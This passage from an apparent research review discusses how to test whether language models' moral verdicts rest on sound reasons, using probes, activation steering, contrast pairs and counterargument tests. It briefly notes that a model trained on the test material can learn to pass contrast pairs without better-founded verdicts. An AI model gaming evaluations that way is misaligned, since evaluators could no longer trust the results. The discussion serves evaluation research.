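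The models represent which standard a phrase invokes. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", they gave the annotators' answer 81 to 92 percent of the time. In seven of the eight small models tested, removing the direction in the activations that carries this information weakened moral judgments by 2 to 11 percent and weakened other judgments less or not at all.

Adding "morally" also made the preference form later, about two thirds of the way through the layers instead of about halfway, for both moral and other norms. A change of wording can therefore alter a model's internal processing without introducing a moral bias, so an internal difference isn't necessarily a suppressed framing effect.

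These results might extend to the doctor's dilemma, but that is conjecture. If they do, the unpleasant sound of "break" may affect the verdict through the same general mechanism as the danger to the partner, and removing the first effect without damaging the second could be difficult. Liga and colleagues tested short phrases outside any conversation and didn't compare models before and after consistency training. When the models had to choose between two labelled options, the ten heads mattered more than every random set in only 6 or 7 of the 14 models, depending on the kind of pair.

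### Representations of moral theories

To look for something closer to reasons, Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the activations at the end of each reasoning step, how the 100 points would be divided among the five theories. The probes' error was 17 to 22 percent lower than that of a baseline that used the step alone. The probes did best at the 63rd of 81 layers in Llama-3.3-70B and the 17th of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B, although they did almost as well at many other layers.

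A tester could use such a probe to check whether the "confidence" wording still shifts the doctor model toward duties after its verdicts have become consistent. But each probe reads the model's state just after it has written the step, so it may be detecting words such as "duty" rather than the considerations that led to the verdict. The labels also come from another model's reading of the text. Human annotators broadly agreed with that model (an average similarity of 0.86 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), which supports the labels as descriptions of the text.

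To test whether the representations affect answers, Huang and colleagues added the average difference between steady and switching runs to the models' activations. Before the intervention, answers that kept to one theory were more accurate than other answers by 2.8 points in Qwen and 1.3 points in Llama. Afterward, they were 4.0 points more accurate in Qwen but 0.2 points less accurate in Llama. Only the altered models ran in a compressed form, so compression may explain part of the change.

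Keeping to one moral theory isn't a sign of competence. In a separate experiment, six OpenAI models using structured reasoning matched the benchmarks' labels 60.8 percent of the time when they could combine theories and 53.4 percent when they had to use only one.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, offer better evidence that moral representations can influence answers. In 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they identified directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with violations of ordinary social norms as a control. Adding these directions to the activations shifted the models' moral answers predictably. But the representations may have different effects when a researcher amplifies them than when someone changes "warn" to "break". *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* concludes that current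 methods can't yet confirm that a verdict rests on morally salient considerations.

### Which tests to combine

A flawed model could pass either test. A model that doesn't respond to morally relevant changes passes on new rewordings, and a model that overreacts to any mention of harm may pass on contrast pairs. Running both tests on the same questions catches many such models, but a model that always sides with employers could still pass unless some pairs exchange the employer's and employee's claims. Success on one kind of moral test may also be poor evidence of success on another. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a study of 2024 models whose answers were consistent within each moral questionnaire, yet whose abstract values were almost unrelated to their judgments of concrete cases.

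Combining tests helps most when they fail for different reasons. In the earlier illustration, agreement after training raised the chance that a verdict was well-founded from 50 to 50.5 percent. If 80 percent of well-founded verdicts and 30 percent of the others also pass the contrast-pair test, passing it then raises the chance to 73 percent. If 70 percent of well-founded verdicts and 35 percent of the others pass the counterargument test, and the results are otherwise independent, passing all three tests raises the chance to 84 percent. But if a model passes both the contrast-pair and counterargument tests by reacting to the same alarming words, the chance stays near 73 percent.

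Giving new rewordings and contrast pairs to the original model, the trained model and a reversed-anchor copy would probably be most informative. Comparing the trained model with the original shows what training changed, and comparing it with the reversed copy shows which measures could distinguish a verdict from its opposite. Good and bad counterarguments would then be most useful on the questions where the models disagree. Removing stated reasons and patching individual components could help explain a surprising result, though patching depends on having found the right components. Developers would have to keep all the test material out of training, because a model trained on contrast pairs can learn to pass them without its verdicts being better founded.

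Two copies of the model, one utilitarian and one Kantian, could pass all these tests and still disagree. Each could keep its verdict under new rewordings, respond to changes in danger and consent, give reasons that pass the removal check, and reject bad objections. The tests would show that neither verdict about the doctor depends on the choice of verb, but choosing between the verdicts would take a moral argument about how to weigh the patient's secrecy against the danger to the partner.
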